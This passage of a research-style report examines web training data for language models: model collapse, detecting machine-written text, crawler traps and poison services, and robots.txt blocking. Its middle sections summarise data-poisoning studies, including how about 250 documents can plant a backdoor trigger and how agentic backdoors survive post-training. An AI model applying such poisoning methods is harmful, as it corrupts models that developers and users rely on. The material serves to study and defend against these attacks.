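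Any cutoff between human and machine writing is partly arbitrary because many articles now mix the two, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out. Open Pangram flagged 94% of the essays and papers that people wrote with a language model, and Binoculars flagged 34%.

### How model collapse works

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that can follow when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term in a 2023 preprint, *The Curse of Recursion*, and published a later version in *Nature* in 2024. The rarest material disappears first, while the writing stays fluent.

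1. Among 1,000 human-written pages, one describes a rare disease of honeybees. A model trained on them learns that the disease comes up about once in a thousand pages.
2. The model writes 1,000 new pages. On average one of them mentions the disease, but the actual number varies by chance. The probability that none does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%.
3. The next model trains only on the new pages. If none of them mentions the disease, this model never learns of it, and neither does any model that comes after.
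4. The cycle repeats. After five generations the disease has vanished in 73% of cases, and after ten in 84%.

A subject that began with ten pages has an 18% chance of vanishing within ten generations, while one that began with 300 has almost no chance of vanishing. The models' only errors in this example come from random sampling. A real model also learns imperfectly, so it should do worse.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that the decline is unavoidable in a simple mathematical setting where each generation of data entirely replaces the last. It measures the damage by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the original data and the final model assign to any event. After *T* generations the expected distance is at least

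$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{T^2 d}{128\pi n}\right),$$

where *d* is the effective number of dimensions of the data and *n* is the smallest sample that any generation trains on. With ten examples per dimension, this lower limit is 9% after 20 generations and 59% after 60.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that model collapse comes from discarding the old data. If developers keep the original text and add machine-written text to it, a page about a bee disease, for example, is still in the training data for the tenth generation of models. The real web is closer to this than to total replacement, because old crawls remain available and people keep writing.

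### How much contamination accumulation can absorb

Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, work out how far this defence stretches. They study a learner that estimates an average from batches of data. A share *α* of each new batch comes from a source centred on the learner's own previous estimate, and the rest comes from nature. The learner can't tell the two apart, so it averages everything it has ever received. Let *V*ₜ be the variance of its estimate after *t* batches, as a multiple of the variance after one clean batch. Then *V*₁ = 1 and

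$$V_t=\left(\frac{t-1+\alpha}{t}\right)^2V_{t-1}+\frac{1}{t^2}.$$

The table applies this formula to several levels of contamination. In the last row, the learner keeps only the newest batch.

| Machine-made share of each new batch | Variance after 10 batches | Variance after 100 batches |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 24% | 0.16 | 0.018 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.056 |
| 90% | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| 100%, old data kept | 1.55 | 1.63 |
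| 100%, old data thrown away | 10 | 100 |

As long as *α* is below one half, new batches keep improving the estimate at the normal rate, with a variance proportional to 1/*t*. Contamination still raises the variance, to about 1/((1 − 2*α*)*t*) for large *t*, so at 24% the learner needs nearly twice as much data to reach the same accuracy. Above one half, progress slows. At 100% with the old data kept, the learner doesn't collapse, because the variance levels off at π²/6 (about 1.64), but it never gets more accurate than it was after its first batch.

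The result was worse in a second task, where the learner has to find a cut-off point on a line from labelled examples and always picks the one that best fits all the labels so far. Amin and colleagues show that its error can stop falling once earlier models supply more than half of the new labels. Other methods reach the right answer at any level of contamination, though the proof doesn't account for how much computing they need. In the averaging task, giving extra weight to the clean first batch helps when contamination is heavy. Web crawls from before 2022 are the closest language models have to a clean first batch, and anyone can give them extra weight.

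In these results *α* describes newly added data, so the comparable figures are the 35% and 50% for new English pages and articles, not the 24% for the whole crawl. Those figures put the English web close to the one-half threshold. However, the comparison is loose because chatbot text online comes from many models, and people choose and edit some of what they publish, whereas the learner in the theory receives its own raw output.

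According to *Context Collapse* (2026), a more pessimistic result, called strong model collapse, shows that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress. The table shows little harm at 24%, probably because the theories assume different kinds of error. In the averaging task, the synthetic data improves as the learner does. If the synthetic data instead contains a fixed error, adding more of it doesn't cancel the error out, and accuracy eventually stops improving, though it doesn't get worse. *Context Collapse* also notes a complaint that researchers use "model collapse" for several distinct failures.

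### What happens when models train on such text

Experiments have mostly found less harm than the theory allows. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested a single round of large-scale training on text that a model had generated for the purpose. This didn't necessarily make the models worse at predicting held-out text, and some mixtures with natural text made them better. Training on textbook-style synthetic data did produce the patterns associated with collapse. However, the researchers chose the generator and the mixture, and no one has that control over the machine-written text posted on the web.

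In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) studied accidental contamination by fine-tuning a model on contaminated text. They found no loss of accuracy that they could attribute to the contamination. Their experiments were small, and none of the contaminating text came from models that had been trained on machine output.

The most direct evidence comes from Hugging Face, which compared web crawls from different years while building FineWeb. The team trained two small models on each of the 96 crawls, using 27 billion tokens per model. Some crawls produced much better models than others. The most recent ones did well, even though phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "as an AI language model", had become much more common in them since early 2023. The team concluded that machine-written text didn't seem to do drastic harm at that scale and might even help, but that the results could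 differ in much larger training runs.

That comparison stopped in spring 2024. Visokay and colleagues estimate that even among .com pages, the most affected type, only 7% were AI-generated or AI-edited in early 2024, rising to 29.5% by August 2026. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for the crawls of 2025 and 2026, though much of the debate depends on it. A university could afford a small version. Hugging Face used roughly 60,000 H100 hours to train two models for each of the 96 crawls, so a dozen recent crawls would take about 7,500 hours, or $15,000 at $2 an hour.

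Benchmark scores could also miss the harm that collapse theory predicts, because a model can lose rare facts and unusual ways of writing without doing worse on a test of common knowledge. Writing style on the web is already changing. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes had become about twice as frequent since 2023, and that the use of a set of words chatbots favour, including "delve" and "tapestry", had more than doubled. Models trained on these pages will learn those habits as if they were habits of human writers.

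### What it would cost to filter the text out

A cautious developer might remove machine-written pages without waiting for proof of harm. Suppose, for illustration, that 24% of pages are machine-written and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly drops 5% of human-written pages. After filtering, the developer keeps 95% of the human-written pages (72.2% of the original total) and 10% of the machine-written ones (2.4% of the total). The remaining set is 74.6% of its original size and still 3.2% machine-written, so the developer needs 1/0.746 = 1.34 times as much raw text to end up with the same amount.

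The next table repeats the sum with Open Pangram's measured error rates and the estimated share for English-only pages.

| | Illustrative detector | Open Pangram, English pages |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written before filtering | 24% | 32.8% |
| Machine-written pages caught | 90% | 72.5% |
| Human pages wrongly dropped | 5% | 4.5% |
| Pages kept | 74.6% | 73.2% |
| Machine-written after filtering | 3.2% | 12.3% |
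| Raw text needed | 1.34 times | 1.37 times |

In both cases the developer needs about a third more raw text, but the free detector leaves four times as much machine writing in the data. It does even worse outside English, where it misses nearly two thirds of machine-written text. On bilingual pages, which make up a quarter of the web pages in the study, it would discard more than a quarter of the human writing. A team that builds multilingual models could therefore lose a good deal of hard-to-replace data by filtering with this detector.

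Filtering requires a third more raw text, which is tolerable where text is plentiful. In the averaging model, leaving the contamination in at 24% nearly doubles the data the learner needs, so filtering would be the better choice there. Language models may not follow that pattern, and Myakala and colleagues warn that they risked discarding useful data when they pruned more text than was contaminated.

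Running the detector also takes computing time. Open Pangram processed 30.1 texts a second in the study by Visokay and colleagues. The estimates below assume that one H100 chip maintains that speed and costs $2 an hour.

| Text to screen | Documents | Chip hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 crawl, pages with enough text | 1.24 billion | 11,500 | $23,000 |
| All crawls since ChatGPT's release | 57 billion | 530,000 | $1.1 million |
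| Olmo 3's web pages after removal of duplicates | 9.7 billion | 90,000 | $180,000 |

Any of these sums is trivial for a frontier lab, but screening every recent crawl would take more than half the budget of an academic group with $2 million. A team can greatly reduce the cost by removing duplicates and junk first, which leaves far fewer documents to screen. The Olmo 3 figure, which covers trillions of tokens, is about 7% of what Ettinger and colleagues estimate the whole model cost to train.

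A smaller detector would need less compute, as FineWeb-Edu's small quality classifier did. Visokay and colleagues tested a 355-million-parameter detector from the makers of Open Pangram, but it caught only 0.5% of machine-written text in other languages. SynthSentry scores whole batches of documents instead of individual pages, using the variety of their vocabulary, the frequency of rare phrases and how much the outputs of three small language models differ on them. Since individual errors tend to average out over a batch, this might work as a first screen that needs little compute, though Myakala and colleagues have tried it only in English and on a small scale.

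The best detector in the study, Pangram's commercial one, caught 71% of machine-written text in languages other than English, about twice as much as the free version. The texts used for that test date from around 2023. Pangram charges by the word, and even with free credits from the company, the researchers ran the detector on only 20,100 of their 5.1 million web pages. A frontier lab can buy the service or build its own equivalent. A public list of flagged pages would spread the cost of detection, but somebody would have to keep it current, because a detector trained on older chatbots may miss text from newer ones.

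### Do quality filters and site reputation already do the job?

Developers discard most of what they crawl, and the discarded pages might include machine-written ones. Visokay and colleagues counted pages before any such filtering, so the machine-written share of training data could be higher or lower than the share they found.

Rule-based filters aren't designed to catch fluent text, and they probably increase the share of AI text in a dataset because they remove short pages, where it is less common, and keep long ones, where it is more common. Some don't reject nonsense either. Zhang and colleagues found that FineWeb's language filter classified a page of random text from a crawler trap as English with 98.5% confidence.

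A quality classifier could raise or lower the share of machine-written text in a training set. FineWeb-Edu's classifier favours explanatory writing, which chatbots produce easily, and it was trained on grades from a chatbot, Llama 3. But it also tends to discard business pages, which are common in the part of the web where machine-written text has grown fastest.

Site reputation is easy to use as a filter because Common Crawl publishes its map of links between domains, but it is an imprecise way to remove AI text. A developer that kept only the top four of the six tiers would lose 70% of the pages, and roughly 18% of the remaining pages would still contain AI text. The 900 or so top-ranked domains have the lowest share of AI text, at 11.6%, but they supply under 3% of pages. The illustrative detector keeps three quarters of the pages, and only 3.2% of those contain AI text. Filtering by type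 of domain works better than filtering by tier, since only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages are AI-generated or AI-edited, but these pages can't replace the rest of the web.

More detailed information about each site might help. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) provides public crawl statistics for individual hosts, combined with quality labels for every page fetched, but its newest crawl is from spring 2024, before most of the growth in machine-written text. Search companies have a richer signal in their own rankings. Graphite reports that AI-generated articles largely fail to appear in Google's results, and suspects that this is why publishers stopped producing more of them. If Graphite's finding is right, Google's ranking already separates much of this text from the rest, and academic researchers have nothing comparable.

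Selecting sites by reputation also helps only if those sites allow crawlers. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 that found AI use in about 9%, mostly at small local papers. Larger papers are therefore a relatively clean source of recent text, but news sites are among those restricting crawlers fastest.

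## Traps and poisoned pages aimed at AI crawlers

Most machine-written pages get into training data by accident, because crawlers collect pages meant for human visitors. But some site owners publish pages specifically for crawlers, hoping to waste a developer's money or spoil its models. A maze of junk pages, an altered picture and a page of plausible errors affect a training corpus in very different ways, although people often call all of them "poison".

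### Who runs the tools, and why

Nepenthes, released in January 2025, is a free crawler trap. Its pages load slowly on purpose, and their random links lead only to more such pages. A Markov generator produces the text by choosing each word based on what tends to follow the words before it, so short phrases look normal but the whole makes no sense. In 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, the trap's pseudonymous creator, Aaron B, calls it partly an art work and partly an expression of rage at the internet becoming "a money extraction panopticon". A site owner can use it to hide real pages among fake addresses or to waste an AI company's computing power.

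Zhang and colleagues sent a crawler into their own copy of Iocaine, a similar trap, and into an ordinary site with pages of the same size. The crawler ran out of pages on the ordinary site after 395 requests, but in the trap it still had 5,053 addresses to visit when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests. A cap on pages per site prevents most of this waste and has almost no downside. Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl averaged only 53 pages per host, and a crawler that spreads its requests that widely wastes few of them on any one trap.

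Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, offers a milder trap to all its customers, including those on free plans. *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) explains that operators soon change tactics when they are blocked, whereas a decoy keeps the crawler busy without revealing that it has been detected. Hidden links lead suspected scrapers to AI-generated pages, and Cloudflare uses these visits to improve its bot detection. The pages contain real scientific facts unrelated to the site, because the company didn't want to spread misinformation. If one of these pages reached a training corpus, it would add ordinary machine-written text. Cloudflare still offered the tool in August 2026, according to its documentation.

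Glaze and Nightshade, two tools from researchers at the University of Chicago, protect images by changing them in ways that people hardly notice but that affect what a model learns. Glaze is meant to stop models from imitating an artist's style, and Nightshade is meant to teach them wrong associations between words and images. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 Nightshade images could corrupt how Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, responded to a prompt. They also cite later work in which simple processing, such as enlarging the image, weakened this sort of protection. Each tool is mentioned over 400 times on Reddit, far more than any text poison (Poison Fountain has 64 mentions), but neither affects models that train only on text.

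Poison Fountain is a web service that generates text and code with deliberate errors. Site owners forward crawlers' requests to it, so the false material appears to come from their own sites. Futurism, citing The Register's anonymous source, reported that the people behind it work for major American AI companies. On their website, they endorse the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens humanity and write, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The operation looks small, since one developer wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit forum and announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026.

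These motives affect who is harmed. Cloudflare tries to spare crawlers it has verified. Someone who wants to damage AI in general has no reason to spare a university, which may be less able than a frontier lab to clean its data afterwards. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* also warns of collateral damage.

### How much of it reaches training data

Zhang and colleagues identified eight web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving this kind of material, then checked what Common Crawl had stored from each between January and June 2026. The archive contained generated pages from three of them.

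| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made trap | 179 | 55 |
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The archive also held 4,353 documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer. The researchers left these sites out of the table because no Reddit post had disclosed them. If each of the six crawls was about as large as August's, all 4,917 documents are about one in 2.6 million of the pages crawled.

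That is a minimum, since most people who set a trap have no reason to announce it. However, the tools' own developers ran all three sites in the table, and the only independent Poison Fountain deployment on the list didn't appear in Common Crawl. Frontier labs may have collected more than Common Crawl did, because site owners choose which crawlers to trap and have more reason to pick OpenAI's than a non-profit's. Outsiders can't check, because the companies don't publish what they fetch.

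FineWeb's filters appear to remove most of the maze pages that Common Crawl archives. Common Crawl had captured 53 pages of the Nepenthes maze in the 2025 crawls that FineWeb draws on. The researchers searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two of those crawls and found one maze page. The two crawls had captured 36 maze pages, and the researchers' copy of FineWeb's filters let through 3% of the archived maze pages, so they expected to find about one.

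### Why filters that judge form miss false content

Filters remove most of the maze text because it is badly formed. False content is harder to filter out. Suppose somebody copies the beekeeper's page on wintering hives and changes one piece of advice to tell readers to open the hive every day in January. The copy has the same punctuation, paragraph lengths and vocabulary as the original, so a filter could reject it only by checking the advice against the fact that cold air kills bees.

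Poison Fountain's output includes a baseball report about the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist, and code that would compile but does in one case what it should do in the other. Three annotators examined 164 samples of its code and found that 66.5% contained an error such as broken logic or the misuse of a real programming library. When Zhang and colleagues ran the service's code through the public pipeline behind StarCoder2, an open model for programming, 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the audited samples that passed, 65.2% were defective, so filtering barely changed the proportion of bad code.

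This tested only the filters. StarCoder2's corpus comes from code repositories and Poison Fountain serves web pages, so somebody would have to upload its code to a repository for it to reach the corpus. Ordinary code also has many faults. Imports that lead nowhere, which software can count, were less common in Poison Fountain's code (3%) than in a standard collection of real code (10%).

Between 0.1% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's prose survived filtering, depending on the pipeline. Most of the losses came from a rule about form that removed genuine technical documentation at an even higher rate, so they don't show that the pipelines can detect poison. Learned classifiers didn't help much either. The one behind FineWeb-Edu gave Poison Fountain's text a slightly higher average score for educational value than FineWeb's own pages (1.21 against 1.14), because it learned to recognize the style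 of educational writing, which the false text shares.

A language model could in principle read each page and judge whether it is true. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the human annotators' written criteria and measured how closely the models' verdicts matched the annotators', on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models scored between 0.16 and 0.57, while the annotators scored 0.92 with one another. Stronger models would probably do better but cost more per page.

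### What 250 documents can do

Poison Fountain took its inspiration from research in which small amounts of poisoned data were enough to harm a model, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. The best-known result of this kind is in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

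Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The documents trained the models to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase, called a trigger, appeared in their input, and to behave normally otherwise. The trigger worked at every model size with 250 documents but never worked reliably with 100.

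The larger models were trained on far more clean text, but this made surprisingly little difference. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models hard to poison. If success depends on the number of documents instead, large models are easier targets, because a larger corpus offers more places to plant the same 250.

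A likely reason is that the trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else, so clean text doesn't teach the model to respond to it differently. The false advice about hives is less likely to influence the model, because the model will also be trained on many pages by beekeepers that give correct advice.

Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern found in the experiment holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier studies had found harder to plant than gibberish. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, so they didn't test whether any would make it through crawling and filtering. They also didn't test whether the trigger would still work after post-training. In a separate experiment, a trigger that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

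Two papers from 2026 partly fill these gaps. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated what would happen to comments that strangers posted on ordinary websites. They estimated that about 0.13% of attempts would end up in a corpus built with Olmo 3's filters. At that rate, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in, which is possible with automated posting but much more work than posting 250 documents. The estimate doesn't account for every defence that sites use against spam.

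They also trained models on text that praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, their largest model, at 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the praised company in 71.5% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary instruction training, the gap almost closed, to 54.0% against 51.3%, though smaller models kept more of the bias.

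A trigger can be more durable. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted one in a model with 4 billion parameters. After clean post-training, the model still produced a harmful action at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. The poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, or around half a million documents. With 2,500 documents and a weaker trigger, the figure was 1.4%, in a single run. So far, nobody has shown that a few hundred documents can plant a seriously harmful behaviour that survives the whole training process.

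### Why general quality is a different matter

Poison Fountain's creators want to make models worse in general, but the 250-document result is little evidence that they can. The service generates new errors for every request, so its pages don't repeat a single pattern as the trigger documents did. Zhang and colleagues trained no models on its output, and nobody seems to have measured its effect directly.

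The closest evidence is from Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, who corrupted part of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The loss roughly followed a power law,

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), ε is the poisoned share of the tokens, and *C* and *a* are fitted constants that change with the model's size and training time. Here the share matters, so clean text does dilute the poison.

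How fast it does so depends on *a*. In a simple smooth model of learning, *a* would be 2, because a little poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and near the best setting the loss grows with the square of that movement. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers. Halder and colleagues suggest this is because much of what a model needs to learn comes from rare examples, and training that is sensitive to rare examples also lets in more poison.

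Trap pages make up an estimated one part in 2.6 million of Common Crawl, a dose 26,000 times smaller than 1% poison. If damage is proportional to the dose raised to the power *a*, it would be 26,000 times smaller than at 1% when *a* is 1, and about 160 times smaller when *a* is 0.5. In either case, today's traps and poison services should have no noticeable effect on a model's general quality. They would have to grow enormously to change that, but one determined person could plausibly produce enough documents for a targeted attack.

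### Who can afford to check

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the developer can then inspect the data. The size of that advantage depends on how much inspection the developer can afford. The table gives rough costs for inspecting the 9.7 billion web documents that Olmo 3's developers had left after removing duplicates. The first row repeats the earlier estimate for a detector of machine-written text. The other rows assume that pages are 1,000 tokens long, that a language model costs $1 per million tokens, and that a person takes five minutes per page at $20 an hour.

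| Check on every document | Cost |
|---|---|
| Detector of machine-written text | $180,000 |
| Language model judges the content once | $9.7 million |
| Person judges the content once | $16 billion |

The cost in the middle row is about 1% of the invented frontier lab's $1 billion budget, but nearly five times the academic group's $2 million budget and more than three times what it cost to train Olmo 3. Judging by the agreement scores above, a single reading by a model would miss a lot.

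A full check might not be worthwhile even for a rich lab if its only purpose is to remove poison. If one page in 2.6 million is poisoned and the checker wrongly rejects 1% of good pages, it will discard about 26,000 good pages for each poisoned one it catches. A full check is easier to justify for code, where a developer can run a program to see what it does, and for subjects such as medicine, where removing ordinary mistakes would also be valuable.

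Checking a text's provenance (where it came from) takes far fewer resources. A blocklist of the three trap sites would have removed all 564 documents, and anyone could share it. Graf and colleagues propose treating comments separately from a page's main text, and comparing successive crawls to flag pages where strangers have added new material. Poison Fountain is harder to catch this way because its pages arrive through other people's sites and their wording changes with every request. A developer could still exclude unknown sites in general, but would lose many small, legitimate ones, quite possibly including the beekeeper's.

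Sharing a corpus can increase or reduce the harm from poisoned pages. A poisoned page in FineWeb goes to everyone who trains on FineWeb. But the maze page was found only because FineWeb is public, and the maintainers can now delete it for all future users, though this won't change models that have already trained on it. A team that paid for a full check could also share its list of rejected documents. Outsiders can't look for pages that a frontier lab's private checks missed.

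Openness also helps attackers, who can study the published filters and test their text against them in advance. Graf and colleagues raise this worry about Olmo, DataComp-LM and FineWeb, but note that nobody has measured how much the extra information helps attackers. They also worry about languages with little text online, where the same number of planted pages makes up a larger share of the corpus and fewer genuine pages contradict them.

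## Whom crawler blocks shut out and what obeying them costs a model

Far more site owners block AI crawlers than set traps for them. Blocking increased rapidly after August 2023, when OpenAI announced that its crawler, GPTBot, would obey robots.txt, so owners could block it by naming it in that file. Whether the blocks favour frontier labs depends on who can still get the pages and how much worse a model is when trained without them.

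### How far blocking has spread

Longpre and colleagues made the first large count of crawler restrictions by auditing 14,000 web domains behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public corpora built from Common Crawl. Their sample combined the nearly 4,000 domains that supplied the most tokens with 10,000 chosen at random from the domains that all three corpora share. They read monthly Wayback Machine copies of each domain's robots.txt and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024. They counted a token as restricted if its domain completely barred at least one crawler run by a set of organizations that included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Common Crawl.

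By that measure, restrictions covered about 1% of the three corpora in mid-2023 and 5–7% by April 2024. In C4 the share was about 5% overall but over 28% among the largest and best-maintained domains. Terms of service that forbid crawling or AI training covered about 45% of C4.

Later counts use different units, so the table gives only a rough idea of the trend.

| Count | What it measures | Share blocked |
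|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, April 2024 | All tokens in C4 | about 5% |
| Longpre and colleagues, April 2024 | Tokens from C4's largest domains | over 28% |
| Fan and colleagues, January 2025 | Tokens in FineWeb-Edu | 8% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, September 2025 | Million most visited sites (GPTBot) | 10.6% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, September 2025 | Thousand most visited sites (GPTBot) | 25.2% |
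| Zyte, September 2026 | "Top sites" closed to AI crawlers | nearly 40% |
| IPTC, 2026 | Sites in its survey (CCBot) | 41.3% |

The 8% comes from *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) and fits the audit's forecast that restrictions would cover another 2–4% of tokens by April 2025. The 2025 site counts come from *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025). The two 2026 figures are weaker evidence of growth. Zyte, which published *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, sells scraping services. IPTC, which published *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, is a standards body for the news media, and its sample probably leans towards publishers.

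Surveys of robots.txt also miss blocks set outside that file. In July 2025 Cloudflare announced that it would block AI crawlers on new customers' sites unless the owner let them in. Cloudflare's servers refuse the request, so a crawler that Cloudflare recognizes can't get the page by ignoring robots.txt. The owner doesn't have to edit any file, so a survey of robots.txt might record the site as open.

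### From blocklists to allowlists

Many sites that restrict AI crawlers list the ones they don't want, so little-known crawlers are blocked less often. In April 2024, sites that held 25.9% of the tokens from C4's largest domains barred OpenAI, compared with 4.9% for Cohere, a smaller AI company, and 4.1% for Meta. The owners of 4.5% of websites barred crawler names that Anthropic says it doesn't own but left out its real crawler, ClaudeBot. Most of these lists would not have blocked a new university crawler.

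Some publishers now refuse every crawler they haven't approved. Deck (2026) reported in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* that Dow Jones, which owns the Wall Street Journal, switched to this approach in May 2026. The Journal's allowlist has more than 60 entries, including search engines and three OpenAI crawlers covered by a licence with the Journal's parent company, News Corp. Southern (2026) also reported in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* that Reuters and Time had adopted allowlists by June. The magazine publisher People Inc. uses technical blocks instead of relying on robots.txt. When it began blocking by default, the number of bots it turned away rose from 2,000 to more than 30,000.

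Publishers have reasons to block crawlers besides licence fees. Deck cites an index of over 5,000 websites on which bots accounted for 34% of page views, and 29% of those bots were related to AI. AI bots therefore accounted for roughly one page view in ten, and sites pay to serve them even though they don't view advertisements.

In November 2026, only about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers disallowed all bots by default. Allowlists are still a serious problem for academic researchers because they block unknown crawlers, which blocklists let through. Dow Jones says it uses its new policy to tell outsiders to negotiate with it directly. A university group with a new crawler would have to persuade each publisher separately, probably without money to offer.

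### What remains on the open web

News sites block crawlers the most. In the 2024 audit, robots.txt restrictions covered nearly 45% of news tokens from the largest domains, up from 3% a year earlier. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 14% of both entertainment sites and news and politics sites blocked GPTBot in 2025, compared with 9% of education sites and 4% of shopping sites. Small sites rarely block crawlers. Only 3.4% of the randomly chosen domains in the audit had a restrictive robots.txt, so a small site like the beekeeper's is probably still open to them.

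The most reliable news outlets are the hardest to crawl. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected robots.txt files from 3,668 outlets rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

| Type of outlet | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

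Crawler blocks have probably changed what ends up in public corpora, though not by much so far. Between a 2020 crawl and a 2025 crawl in FineWeb, the share of tokens from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also scored sites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared them on Twitter. Strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% to 31.0% of tokens, presumably counting only text from sites with a score. (Their discussion section gives much larger increases, of 44% to 55%, from the years before 2023 to the years after.) They don't claim that blocks caused the shift, but that explanation would be consistent with how blocking changed. In September 2022, balanced and partisan sites blocked Common Crawl at about the same rate, and balanced sites now block AI crawlers more than twice as often as partisan ones.

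Other measures of the remaining text show little damage. Fan and colleagues sorted FineWeb-Edu by topic and format and found that removing blocked sites slightly reduced the share of news and science, slightly increased the share of personal blogging, and otherwise barely changed the mix. The share of FineWeb that scored well for educational value even rose, from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. However, some of that increase could come from chatbot-written text, because the classifier favours its explanatory style. Blocks may also leave a larger share of machine-written text, since they are most common on popular sites and well-connected domains have the least of it.

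### Who can still get a blocked page

OpenAI faces more blocks than anyone else, so at first sight the restrictions seem to hurt a frontier lab most.

| Crawler or label | Tokens from C4's largest domains, April 2024 | Million most visited sites, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% | 10.6% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Google's AI training label | 9.8% | 8.9% |
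| Google Search | 1.0% | 4.0% |

However, a large company can often get the page another way. It can pay for a licence, and the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Bild and Le Monde all let OpenAI's crawlers in while blocking others. Google has a further advantage because its search crawler fetches pages even when sites use Google-Extended, the label for asking Google not to train AI on them. A site that wants to keep its text off Google's servers has to drop out of Google's search results, which few owners would accept. Google may well honour the label, but unlike Common Crawl, which never gets the page, it already has the text if the rules change or the publisher agrees to a price.

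Chatbots also fetch pages while answering questions. According to Fox's *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* (2026), most programs that do this at a user's request ignore robots.txt, so a site that wants to stop them has to refuse their requests at its server. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that a company that trains on its users' chats could end up training on text from a site that blocked its training crawler. Among the million most visited sites, 10.6% blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, but only 6.5% blocked the crawler OpenAI uses for live requests.

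Outright disobedience of robots.txt is harder to measure. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies, by Liu and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, which found that the declared crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed it. But Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, of sending disguised crawlers to sites that had refused its normal ones. Tests of declared crawlers also can't show what data a company buys from scraping firms that don't identify it as a customer.

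A crawler can read a site's robots.txt file once and then fetch many pages, so a low share of requests for that file doesn't show that a company ignored the rules. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests to some 50 publisher sites in 30 days, and that 0.15% were for robots.txt. That is about 1.5 million requests for the file, or about 1,000 per site per day.

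Academic researchers have few of these alternatives. In BetaKit's *Academics, nonprofits caught in middle of data consent fight*, Shayne Longpre, who led the 2024 audit, says small companies, archives, academics and non-profits suffer most, partly because they can't afford sophisticated crawlers. Universities may also obey rules that a company would test in court. The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, puts each dataset through a five-step review covering copyright, ethics and permissions.

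A careful academic group can even end up obeying blocks meant for others. To build their compliant corpus, Fan and colleagues checked robots.txt for rules that name any of eleven AI crawlers, including those of ByteDance, Huawei and Apple, and for rules that apply to all crawlers. Under this approach, a newspaper that gives OpenAI access under a licence and blocks everyone else drops out of the academic corpus but stays in OpenAI's. The blocks therefore restrict academic groups and frontier labs unequally. However, the evidence only shows which ways of getting blocked text are open, and outsiders can't see how much of it frontier labs actually collect in those ways.

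### The fight over Common Crawl

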